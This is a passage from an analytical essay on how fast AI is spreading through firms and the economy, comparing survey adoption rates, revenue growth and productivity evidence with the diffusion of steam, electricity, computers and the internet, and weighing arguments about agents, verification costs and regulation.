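| Ramp | Firms in its records that paid for an AI product that month | 56% | September 2026 |
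| Atlanta Fed | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% | November 2025 |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | Nearly 90% | May and June 2026 |

Part of the spread comes from the difference between counting firms and counting their employees. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, so they dominate any count of firms, yet they employ only 27% of workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of the total and employ 56% of workers. In October 2026 about 23% of the small firms used AI, as did 28% of firms with 50 to 99 employees, 34% of those with 100 to 249, and 41% of the largest. Weighting those rates by employment gives

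0.266 × 23 + 0.076 × 28 + 0.097 × 34 + 0.562 × 41 ≈ 35%

where a plain count of firms gives about 23%. The Census Bureau ran a special supplement to its survey in the winter of 2025–26, and the working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found a similar gap in it, with 18% of firms using AI but 32% when weighted by employment.

Allen thinks the estimates probably diverge mainly because the surveys sample different groups and count different units. The Census supplement suggests that weighting by employment explains only 14 of the 60 percentage points between the Census figure of 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%.

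Much of the remaining gap may depend on who answers and how they interpret the question. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives, who may know about projects across the company and may also feel pressure to report using AI. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their firm uses it. Some may also think only of substantial uses, especially if they remember the earlier question. If one department uses a chatbot, the chief executive might reasonably say the firm uses AI, while the accountant who fills in the government form might just as reasonably say it doesn't.

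### How long the remaining firms might take

The logistic curve that Griliches fitted to hybrid corn gives a rough idea of how long AI might take to reach most firms. The Census share rose from 17% to 24% in eleven months, so the natural logarithm of the odds that a firm uses AI grew at about 0.47 a year. Going from 10% to 90% of firms requires an increase of 4.39, which would take about nine years at that rate. On this curve, half of American firms would use AI by early 2029 and 90% by late 2033.

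Answers to the older, narrower question imply nearly the same speed. A rise from 3.7% to 10% in 25 months gives a b of 0.51 and a climb of a little under nine years. Firms seem to have adopted AI at a fairly steady pace over three years in which the models improved enormously. Adoption may have sped up recently. Starting the calculation from a low result of 17.5% in February 2026 would shorten the climb to less than seven years, but the results vary too much for a few months of data to confirm this.

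Nine years would be fast by historical standards. It falls within the range for hybrid corn and is about a third of the time electric motors took.

But the estimate assumes that every firm will eventually adopt AI, which can't be confirmed from the data. If only half of firms ever find AI worth using, the same two figures imply that adoption will go from 10% to 90% of those firms in about seven years. Better models could also increase the share of firms that eventually adopt AI, as the Farmall did for tractors on farms in corn country.

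Businesses have predicted their AI use fairly well so far, though they have slightly underestimated it. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 20 to 23% of firms told the Census Bureau that they expected to be using AI within six months. By November, 25% of firms were using it.

A single logistic curve fits use among workers less well. On such a curve, the rise from 33% to 45% over seven quarters implies that going from 10% to 90% takes about 15 years, yet use had gone from almost nothing to a third of workers within two years of ChatGPT's release. Perhaps the people with the most obvious uses for a chatbot started quickly, and many of the others have jobs where it helps less.

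### Many users and few hours

All these figures measure whether AI is used at all, which can mean anything from writing one email with it to rebuilding a business around it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed senior managers at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, asking both whether they used AI and how much. On average across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but usage averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

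That is less than 4% of a 40-hour week, so even if AI had doubled what these executives got done in that time, their total output would have risen by less than 4%. It is therefore not very surprising that 89% of them reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment.

Workers also use AI less often than the headline figures suggest. In November 2025, 41% of employed Americans used generative AI at work, but only 12% used it every day, according to figures from Bick and colleagues that Allen reports. Gallup put daily use at 8% in mid-2025 and 15% a year later, so it may have nearly doubled.

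Most firms that use AI use it in only a few business functions. The Census supplement asked about 15 functions, such as finance, customer service and research. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer, most often sales and marketing. Two thirds of the firms that used AI used it only to help people with their tasks, not to take tasks over.

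Some workers also adopt AI without their firm deciding to. In the same supplement, some firms did not report using AI although their workers used it, and others reported using AI although their workers did not use it in their tasks. Organisations seem to be catching up with their staff. Gallup found that adoption by organisations had grown more slowly than individual use until the second quarter of 2026, when the share of employees who said their organisation had adopted AI tools jumped to 47%, from 41% a quarter earlier.

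On the six-stage path from capability to social change, a large minority of workers and a quarter of American firms have reached adoption, but far fewer firms have begun to reorganise. Hours of use are becoming a worse measure of how much work AI does, because someone can spend five minutes giving an AI agent a task that takes it hours, and a survey would record only the five minutes.

### AI on the same clock as earlier technologies

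Esposito and Zhang compared AI with earlier technologies by counting the years from each one's first usable product. They chose the 1896 power line from Niagara Falls for electricity, the Apple II and two rivals in 1977 for personal computers, and the commercial opening of the internet in 1995. For AI, they chose GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019.

| Technology | Starting year | How far it had spread |
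|---|---|---|
| Electric motors | 1896 | 10% of factory power after 8 years |
| Computers | 1977 | 25% of workers after 7 years, 37% after 12, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | 1995 | 16% of workers after about 2 years, 26% after 5, 42% after 6 |
| Generative AI | 2019 | 33% of workers after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

Measured this way, AI has spread through workplaces about as fast as the internet and much faster than computers. The pattern is similar for use at home. Between 39% and 45% of adults used generative AI after five to six years. Household internet access reached that level after five years, but computer ownership took 22 years and electric service took 26.

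Both researchers work for micro1, an AI company, so they have an interest in how people see the technology. This is more of a concern for their argument that new firms will replace lost jobs than for this comparison, which relies mostly on government surveys and is not favorable to AI. The choice of starting years is a bigger problem for the comparison.

GPT-2 is an odd choice for a first usable product, because few people could use it for work. If we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 instead, generative AI reached 33% of workers in under two years and 45% in three and a half, well ahead of the internet, which took about six years to reach 42%.

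The starting year for electricity has the opposite problem, because Edison was already selling power from his Pearl Street station in 1882. Counting from that year, motors took 22 years, not eight, to supply a tenth of factory power. Depending on the starting years chosen, one could reasonably argue that AI is spreading as fast as the internet did or nearly twice as fast, and that it is modestly or vastly ahead of electricity. AI is ahead of computers whichever of these starting years is used.

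The comparison also favours AI because it runs on computers and connections that most offices already had. Factory motors are the hardest to compare, because their figure measures how much power they supplied, while the other three measure how many people used the technology at all. Measured by the work each did, electric motors in 1904 may well have been further along than AI was at the time of most of these surveys.

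### What the Federal Reserve's economists have found

The clearest effect of AI on the American economy so far comes from building the equipment to run it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper published in November, describes a steep rise in spending on data centres and their chips. According to a summary of the paper by the Chinese financial site 金融界 (Jinrongjie), *美联储论文揭示AI繁荣背后现实落差* (2026), plans for new data centres came to more than $1 trillion in 2025, up from almost $300 billion in 2024. By the end of 2027, spending on projects already announced could run at over $880 billion a year, more than 2% of GDP.

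About half of this money goes to imports, which do not count towards American output. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) uses the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate that GDP would be only about 0.3% lower without the construction boom. If the rise in share prices that came with the boom had not happened either, GDP would be about 0.6% lower and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points higher. Furman stresses that these estimates come from a single model.

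They also measure the effect of spending money rather than the effect of using AI. Data centres that nobody used would raise GDP in much the same way during construction. The boom also makes some things more expensive for now. Prices in one category of consumer electronics, software and media rose by nearly 8% in the year to March 2026, after previously falling by about 3% a year. Projects also have to wait for equipment, and the delivery time for some gas turbines has grown from two years to more than five.

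Few employers report that AI has changed how many people they employ. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares two Census Bureau surveys that asked firms about AI's effect over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% said AI had increased their employment and 2.6% said it had reduced it. Two years later the figures were 2.3% and 2.0%, and the other 95.7% reported no change. These are percentages of firms, not jobs, but large and small firms gave similar answers.

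Carollo and colleagues also conclude that AI's effects on the labour market look small and mixed. They find the main signs of change among young workers and in a few narrow occupations. Firms in a New York Fed survey more often reported retraining workers because of AI than laying them off.

This may change as firms use AI more deeply. In the Census supplement, firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report cutting jobs. Workers' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link to job cuts once those two factors were taken into account. This fits the idea that large effects on employment come from reorganising firms rather than giving staff a chatbot, but it is only a correlation, and just 2% of firms reported any AI-related cuts.

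### Why the productivity figures have hardly moved

*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), another Federal Reserve note, sorts industries into three groups by their exposure to AI, with information, finance and professional services in the top group and construction and transport in the bottom one. Labour productivity has grown faster in the more exposed industries, but the trends in all three groups have stayed fairly steady over time. If AI had started making the economy much more productive after 2022, the gains should have appeared first in the industries that can use it most, widening the gap between the groups.

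American productivity growth has risen in recent years. Carollo and colleagues think the rise mostly reflects causes that predate generative AI. Furman believes AI has begun to add a little to growth, but calls the signs debatable.

Controlled studies, on the other hand, consistently find that AI makes people faster at particular tasks. Both findings can be right, because a task is only part of a job. If a programmer spends a fifth of the week writing code and AI speeds up that part by 10%, the week's work takes only about 2% less time. The saving shrinks further if the code has to wait for someone to approve it. In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) quotes workplace consultant Brian Elliott as saying that AI has sped up writing code but not deciding what to do with it.

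People may also overestimate what they have gained. In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that American executives reported larger productivity gains than were measured. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers how much time AI saves them. Poleg, who charts their results, says the time saved is still a small share of working hours and is rising slowly.

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, goes further and argues that AI has brought no financial payoff to American companies outside the technology sector. His evidence, which Peck also cites, is that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at large listed companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. Those figures don't support so strong a conclusion, because competition can force companies to pass the gains from a new technology on to customers through lower prices, so revenue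 per worker and margins may not rise. But the figures do make it unlikely that many large companies have found uses of AI that their competitors cannot copy.

According to surveys, most firms do not use AI and the rest use it for a few tasks, so it cannot yet have raised national productivity by much. This is a simpler explanation for flat productivity than a J-curve, although the early part of a J-curve would look the same. Soto and colleagues judge that the economy is in a building phase and that broad replacement of workers has not begun.

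Executives expect this to change within a few years. Those in Yotzov and colleagues' survey predicted that AI would raise productivity at their own firms by an average of 1.4% over three years, and American executives predicted 2.25%. The American figure comes to about 0.75% a year, a little more than half of the roughly 1.3 percentage points that the computer boom of 1995 to 2004 added to annual productivity growth in the United States.

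They also expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over the three years, which would mean about 1.75 million fewer jobs across the four countries. American employees who answered the same questions expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Executives probably know more about their firms' plans, but they gave these answers before the much more capable models of 2026 came out. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours a week also may not be a good judge of what it will do by 2028.

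### Anthropic's revenue

The best evidence that AI could affect the economy faster than earlier technologies is the growth in what customers pay for it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.6 billion the previous quarter and $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Its revenue therefore grew twelvefold in a year, doubling every 3.3 months on average.

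New users can account for only a small part of this growth, because the share of American firms using AI grew only about 1.4-fold in eleven months. Some of the rest may have come from competitors' customers, but most of it probably came from customers who used far more AI than before. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) explains that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charges for the amount of data its models process. A customer who runs agents all day therefore pays much more than one who asks a chatbot a few questions, so revenue reflects growth in intensive use that surveys of users miss.

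However, Anthropic's sales growth may reflect the activity of a fairly small group. Allen suggests that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. If programmers account for a large part of Anthropic's sales, the company could grow twelvefold while most offices change very little.

Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third, though its growth compared with a year earlier has not slowed. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that revenue had grown about tenfold in each of the previous three years, and he guessed that growth would slow somewhat in 2026. His figure of $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025 seems to be a yearly rate reached by the end of that year, since the company's filing implies sales of only about $2.5 billion in the first nine months.

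At 47% growth a quarter, revenue would still be about 4.7 times as large after a year. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, so use grew somewhat faster than sales. The company warns in its filing that it does not expect comparable growth to continue and that revenue may not grow at all. Its operating loss in the quarter was $567 million, partly because it had to buy computing power on expensive short-term contracts.

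Anthropic is still small relative to the American economy, despite its fast growth. At last quarter's rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year, equal to about 0.2% of American GDP, and some of that comes from customers abroad. Steam engines accounted for a larger share of British income in the early nineteenth century and still hardly affected economic growth, but the stock of engines grew far more slowly than Anthropic's revenue. If that revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would equal about 1% of American GDP a year later.

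Customers' spending on AI does not show that they are getting their money's worth. Peck describes a dinner of personnel executives, one of whom had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear explanation of what the spending had achieved. Others said that companies might need to redesign entire workflows before the tools justified their cost. Some banks are holding back because they fear hackers or liability for an AI agent's mistakes. Anthropic lists "the natural resistance to change within organizations" among the obstacles to its growth.

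## Whether AI can remove the delays that slowed earlier technologies

Resistance to change inside organisations also slowed steam and electricity. People had to carry out every step of introducing them, from finding a use for the motor and redesigning the factory to training the workers and persuading the owner. The main reason to expect AI to spread faster is that an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks by operating other software, could do much of this work itself. It could read a firm's records, write the software that connects it to them, draft new procedures and teach the staff. If agents also got better at this with practice, each installation would go faster than the last.

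Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares such a system to a skilled and enterprising immigrant, who can join the economy without anyone redesigning it. An immigrant like this looks for something useful to do, learns local customs on the job, and may be working within weeks. Byrnes argues that an AI with these abilities could do the same, so engines and motors would be the wrong comparison. When he wrote this in 2024, he thought no existing AI came close and that building one would require a new kind of learning algorithm.

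The comparison is useful, but some immigrants wait a long time to use their skills. A skilled surgeon trained abroad may spend years requalifying before operating. Immigrants also join an economy built for people, in which employers already know how to interview, supervise, insure and dismiss workers. And a country that easily absorbs thousands of engineers a year might struggle if enough arrived in one year to double its total.

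The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks the speed of AI's spread depends on whether it is a complement, which makes a worker more productive, or a substitute, which does the work instead. Complements spread slowly because every user has to learn them, while substitutes can take over as soon as they are good enough. Branwen had been asking artists about decorative initial letters for his website, which looked likely to take months and cost thousands of dollars. Once image generators could draw them well enough, he gave up the search that night and made the letters with AI.

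Branwen was the customer, the manager and the judge of quality, and a bad letter would have hurt nobody. Larger substitutions can take much longer. Mechanical switches took decades to replace telephone operators because AT&T had to install expensive equipment city by city. AI requires no such city-by-city installation, so Branwen's argument is stronger for AI than for most earlier substitutes, at least where one person can decide to switch and can judge the result.

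In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel instead calls slow diffusion "cope", a comforting excuse for abilities that the models lack. He argues that an AI that could really work like a person would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and the company could copy one that had already proved itself. Firms hire people all the time despite the trouble and risk, so he concludes that if they don't hire AI in the same way, it must be less useful than a person.

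Patel's example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher said a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because human workers don't need a separate training programme for each small task in a particular laboratory. They learn such tasks from a few words of correction, which current models mostly can't do.

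Patel expected human-level learning on the job to take another five to ten years, with an explosive effect afterwards, so he is not claiming that AI is already spreading fast. If he is right, better models should quickly lead to more use, but if organisations are the obstacle, better models should make little difference for years. The figures so far are mixed. The share of American firms using AI has grown fairly steadily through three years of rapid improvement in the models, as one would expect if organisations set the pace. But spending by existing customers has risen sharply as agents improved, which fits Patel's view better.

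### The case for delay

Narayanan and Kapoor start with decisions in which mistakes hurt people. They listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction in decisions about individuals, such as predicting who might commit another crime or mistreat a child. Most rely on simple formulas that are decades old, although far more powerful methods exist. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this largely to safety, because complex models can fail in ways that testing misses. For example, the health software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in testing it was partly identifying cases that doctors already suspected.

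They also argue that AI can gain some knowledge only through use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned to play chess better than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can drive in more places and collect data for building still better ones. But this took more than two decades, because developers could not safely test unreliable cars on a large number of roads. Companies also leave much of what they know unwritten and are wary of sharing the rest, so AI may have to learn separately in each industry, or even in each firm. To discover new things about medicines or economic policy, it would need experiments on people, which societies limit for good reason.

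Their third argument is that test scores exaggerate how ready AI is for real work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but the exam rewards recalling legal knowledge, which language models do well. A lawyer preparing a court filing has to choose a strategy, and good lawyers disagree about which one to choose. Automating such judgments would change the profession most, but they are the hardest to score. In a talk, Narayanan cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Official projections instead show the profession growing for decades, and Narayanan doubts that the reason is any particular skill at which radiologists still beat AI.

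Amodei sells AI, so he has reason to play down such delays, yet he describes them in detail. In his interview with Patel, he used the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. An individual developer can simply start using it. At a large company, lawyers have to approve it, it has to pass security and compliance checks, and someone has to set up everyone's access. Executives who know little about AI have to decide that it is worth perhaps $50 million, then explain to managers two levels below them how 3,000 developers will start using it. Fiddly jobs, such as changing a security permission or rewriting an old program that checks code before release, also cause delays. The model can rewrite the program, but somebody has to notice the problem and ask it to.

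Some customers want the product so much that they take shortcuts in their usual purchasing process. But Amodei thinks even a "country of geniuses in a data center" would face some delays. If it invented a cure for every disease, people would still have to manufacture the drugs, get them approved and distribute them. He guesses that trillions of dollars in revenue might come one or two years after such a system, or five at the very most. Uncertainty about this timing also limits how fast Anthropic can grow. It has to order computing power a year or two ahead, and he said ordering for a boom that came one year late could bankrupt the company.

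### The cost of checking

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) that AI creates a delay that computers mostly avoided. A language model can produce a plausible falsehood, so someone who knows the subject has to check its work, a burden Frey calls the "verification tax". Older tools needed less of this checking, because a spreadsheet may contain bad data but does its arithmetic correctly, and a search engine lists books that exist. In the spring of 2026, the prestigious New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with citations that AI had fabricated. The firm's own reviewers missed the errors, and the opposing lawyers found them.

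A simple formula shows when checking cancels out the gain. Suppose a job takes a person T hours, an AI gets it right with probability p, and checking the result takes c hours. If the person has to redo every failed job from the beginning, the hours saved on an average job are

p·T − c

For a 20-hour job that takes 4 hours to check, AI saves time only if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. At a 10% success rate it wastes 2 hours per job, and at 90% it saves 14. If checking takes 10 hours, the success rate has to exceed 50%. A small improvement in a model can therefore be enough for it to start saving time, which is one way steady progress in capability could produce a sudden rise in use.

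Frey cites two studies that fit this pattern. In customer support, where the work is standardised and fairly easy to judge, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average. In a trial by METR, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer when they could use AI, largely because they spent time instructing it, waiting for it and correcting its code. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. It is better evidence that people can misjudge whether AI saves them time, because the programmers thought it had made them faster, as Patel pointed out to Amodei.

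Frey treats the need to check AI's work as a limit on what AI can achieve until courts, insurers and professional bodies develop standards for checking. He also worries that firms will hire fewer juniors and so lose the experts they need to do it. But less checking should be needed as models become more reliable. Managers do not redo all the work of a colleague they trust, and they would presumably treat an AI with the same record similarly. Machines can also do some of the checking, for instance by running tests on code. Frey's argument therefore applies best to work whose errors show up late or do serious damage.

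### Replies and concessions

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, argues in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the wrong adopters, because the most aggressive users set the pace, not the most careful. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can ask ChatGPT about a treatment plan today without anyone's approval. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Such a large gap between similar uses suggests that the surveys reached different doctors or asked about different things, so neither is a good basis for a claim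 about the profession.

The forecasters care most about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies are expert users of their own models, face few regulations and can put new models to work immediately. The forecasters also reject the idea that learning from experience must take decades. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so self-driving cars may have taken so long because today's AI needs a lot of data, not because of a fixed limit on how fast it can learn. The forecasters accept that factories and robots present more obstacles, but don't think these are insurmountable.

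Their point about aggressive users is convincing for AI research and for misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) themselves accept it for misuse, noting that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. The point is weaker for national productivity, which also depends on hospitals and food distributors that adopt AI slowly. Aggressive firms can speed up adoption by taking customers from slower ones, but in the French cotton industry it took decades for one set of firms to replace another.

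Narayanan and Kapoor now think that diffusion has probably become slightly faster because a new AI feature reaches everyone at once. People who got the internet in the 1990s often waited years for prices to fall, and meanwhile practised at work or at a friend's house. But Narayanan and Kapoor insist that "deployment is not diffusion". Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. They also think that an AI improving its own design could not overcome obstacles outside the AI system, such as regulation, though they add in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does achieve such self-improvement.

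In November 2025 both camps published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Such a system could automate one task and then the next task that people moved on to. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. They don't expect this, because they think such a system could develop only through long experience in the world. The forecasters think AI companies could build it largely by automating their own research.

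The statement's shared expectation that AI would not be able to operate on its own for long periods before strong AGI now looks wrong. Six months later, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote of mounting evidence that agents can work almost independently on certain tasks for a very long time. They wrote this despite having many doubts about the example they were discussing, Google's report that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. The single prompt behind the project ran to many thousands of lines, and Google had not released the prompt, the code or the logs.

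*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay, objects that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "impacts arrive gradually" to the conclusion that AI resembles past technologies. This seems right, because impacts would also start gradually if AI had to pass a threshold of reliability before firms could hand it whole jobs.

### The old delays one by one

AI has shortened the delay caused by high costs more than any other delay. A Newcomen engine was a large investment, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free. The cost of running a model of a given ability also falls sharply every year, whereas the yearly cost of a steam horsepower took about a century to fall by three quarters. But firms that run agents all day can face very large bills, and some of the waiting has moved from customers to suppliers, who need data centres and power stations.

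For office work, AI also avoids most of the delay from durable equipment, because it runs on computers that firms already have. But old software can slow adoption, as line shafts did in factories. Air traffic control in the United States still depends on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are well known. AI can help rewrite old programs, but it can't make a factory's machines wear out sooner. Whether an owner replaces them early also depends on the size of the gain. An owner who keeps an old plant running at 90 cents per dollar of sales, because a new one would cost 95, would replace it if AI brought the cost of the new plant down to 80.

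AI speeds up part of the redesign of work. A French mill owner who chose a bad layout was stuck with the building, but a firm can try a new software workflow and drop it within a week. An AI agent can also draft ten alternatives overnight, but it can't settle which department loses staff or who answers for a mistake, and those decisions often delay the rest of the redesign. AI companies still rely on people to help their customers reorganise. OpenAI has sent engineers to work with the machinery maker John Deere and directly with farmers, much as Detroit Edison sent engineers to factories in 1905.

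A lack of skills should delay AI less than it delayed computers, since people can instruct AI in ordinary language. Supervising it well is harder to learn. The programmer Simon Willison has said that managing coding agents leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

AI does little to shorten the time needed to build trust, and rapid progress may lengthen it. If a system handles n cases without a serious error, statisticians can be 95% confident that its rate of serious errors is below about 3/n. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a hospital would need about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A hospital with 1,000 suitable cases a year would need 30 years, whereas 100 such hospitals sharing their results would need less than four months. Sharing records could therefore save more time than improving the model. But developers now release new versions every few months,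 and each may fail in new ways, so a cautious hospital would have to restart its count with each version.

Law delays some uses of AI much more than others, because only some need permission first. Even if AI drafts the application for a new drug, patients still have to take the drug long enough to show whether it works. Narayanan and Kapoor want some of these delays to remain, because they see liability and regulation as ways to keep people in control of AI.

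### What a tenfold speed-up would save

Suppose a new technology would take 40 years to integrate if people did all the work, and that AI can do 70% of this ten times faster. The 28 years that it can speed up shrink to 2.8. The other 12 years stay as they are, so the whole process takes 14.8 years. In general, the new duration is

40 · (1 − f + f/s)

where f is the share that AI can speed up and s is how many times faster it goes. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Amodei invoked it to explain why automating most of AI research doesn't speed up all of it equally.

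| Share that AI can speed up | Duration if that share goes 10 times faster | Duration if it goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 22.0 years | 20.2 years |
| 70% | 14.8 years | 12.3 years |
| 90% | 7.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 99% | 4.4 years | 0.8 years |

If AI can take over 70% of the process, the rest would still take 12 years, even if AI were infinitely fast. Raising the share from 70% to 90% saves about seven years, while raising the speed from ten times to a hundred saves two and a half. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of the process AI can take over. Byrnes's immigrant analogy fits near the bottom of the table, and Narayanan and Kapoor's view fits near the top.

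The calculation is an illustration, not a forecast, and its 40-year figure comes from the history of electricity. Factory owners spent some of that time waiting for power to become cheap and for old factories to wear out, not doing work that could have gone faster. AI may face less of this waiting, or different kinds. The formula also assumes that the steps happen one after another. If a firm can train its staff while its lawyers review the contract, the steps overlap and the total time falls.

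### Whether agents can do whole jobs

AI can take over most of its own integration only if agents can complete whole jobs, not just help with parts of them. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests this with freelance projects that clients paid for, measuring how often an agent's work is judged at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time scored 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, compared with about 21% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

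In the earlier example of a 20-hour job with 4 hours of checking, a 2.5% success rate would waste 3.5 hours per job, while a 41.3% success rate would save a little over 4. On these assumptions, trying an agent first became worthwhile within about a year. The two models at 21% would have barely broken even.

The index measures only part of what integration requires. A freelance project comes with a description of what the client wants, so somebody has already found the problem, decided to pay for a solution and collected the files. The index also leaves out work that depends on talking with a client or belonging to a team. An agent that failed on nearly three projects in five could not yet run a department unsupervised. But a client who would have hired a freelancer can already give some of that work to an agent without reorganising anything, as Branwen did.

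In software, AI has sped up the task of writing code much more than the job as a whole. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (October 2026), Anthropic told investors that each engineer was contributing more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Code volume doesn't measure how much useful software they produced, however. In February, when AI was already writing 90% of the lines at Anthropic, Amodei told Patel that he put the overall speed-up from coding models at only 15 to 20%, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier.

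Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, explain the gap by dividing the work into deciding what to build, building it, and delivering something the team can answer for. They argue that AI has sped up the building, but that writing code was never the bottleneck. Studies from before coding agents found that developers spent 9% to 61% of their time coding. Narayanan and Kapoor think better models will not speed up the other two parts much, because once AI can make a decision for everyone, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage and people move on to harder ones.

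In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tested how much of the gain in writing code carries through to finished software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared three generations of AI tools and counted "commits", the batches of changes that developers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. As Narayanan and Kapoor report, lines of code rose eightfold, but developers released only 30% more finished software. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps and no increase in total use.

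They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a standard formula with equal weights, an elasticity of 0.25 gives

output = (½·C⁻³ + ½·H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where C is the amount of code, H is the human work around it, and both start at 1. Multiplying C by eight raises output by 26%, close to what the researchers observed, and unlimited code would add almost nothing more. If the human part also went twice as fast, output would rise about 2.5-fold. The equal weights are a guess, but any similar choice leads to the same conclusion, that further progress depends on the work around the code.

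Better models may be able to do some of this work. Demirer told MIT Sloan that some of the bottlenecks are "truly technical and mechanical tasks" that people have to finish because AI does them badly. This counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that limited capability does not hold back the other two parts of the job. The study also appeared in May 2026, before the agents that did much better on freelance projects in November.

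Employment figures suggest that few firms have replaced programmers outright. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve research that found the number of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether AI contributed. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may be reluctant to say so on an official form, though several of them credit AI when they speak to investors.

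### AI's share of AI research

AI has gone furthest in taking over its own development. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work. The estimate relied on ratings of Claude's contribution by Anthropic's own models, and an outside researcher might rate it differently.

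The figure also measures who led the work, not how much faster it went or how much it mattered. If the 26% had taken no time and people had done the rest at their old pace, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Anthropic's staff informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up. If both numbers are roughly right, AI must also have greatly accelerated the work that people still led, but the staff may have overestimated the speed-up, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

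Neither number transfers easily to other industries. Anthropic's researchers know the tool better than almost anyone, their code and experiments are already on computers that Claude can use, and they can often see within hours or days whether an idea worked. They need no outside approval to change how they work. A bank that wanted to put an agent in charge of a quarter of its lending decisions would first have to satisfy its regulator, and might not learn for years how many of the loans had gone bad.

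## Long-run growth and the claim that each transition is faster than the last

People who expect AI to take decades to change society usually cite steam, electricity and computers, all from the last three centuries. A longer history gives some support to a faster forecast. Farming took thousands of years to spread and industry took centuries, so another transition of the same importance might take decades or less.

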